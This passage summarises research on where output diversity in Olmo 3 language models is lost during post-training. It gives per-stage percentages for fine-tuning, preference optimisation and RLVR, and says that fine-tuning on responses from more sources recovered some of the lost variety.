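Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output variety after each training stage in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, turned each final answer into an embedding and calculated the average distance between pairs of embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the untrained model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

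| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | RLVR | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RLVR only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity came from fine-tuning. The Think version learned from the solutions of just two other models, which probably explains why its answers became so similar.

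The 93% for RLVR alone is less reassuring than it looks, because that training may have changed the models little. On school word problems, these models scored between 49% and 61%, compared with 56% for the untrained model. Their stories kept almost all of the original variety but won only about half of their comparisons against the untrained model's.

RLVR can sharply reduce the variety of a model's answers on tasks like those it rewards. On school word problems, the RLVR stage of the Instruct version removed 37% of the untrained model's variety. Some of that loss is welcome, since a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming tasks, compared with 83% on IFEval.

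*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that an earlier model, OLMo-2-7B, gave less varied responses to general requests after every training stage, including RLVR. The same pattern appears in the Instruct version of Olmo 3 but not in the Think version, whose variety had already fallen so far that it could hardly fall further.

A later open-ended stage might not restore variety. In the Instruct version, preference optimisation, the stage most like training with a reward model, removed more than four times as much variety as RLVR did. Fine-tuning on responses from more sources worked better. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, and this step recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety.
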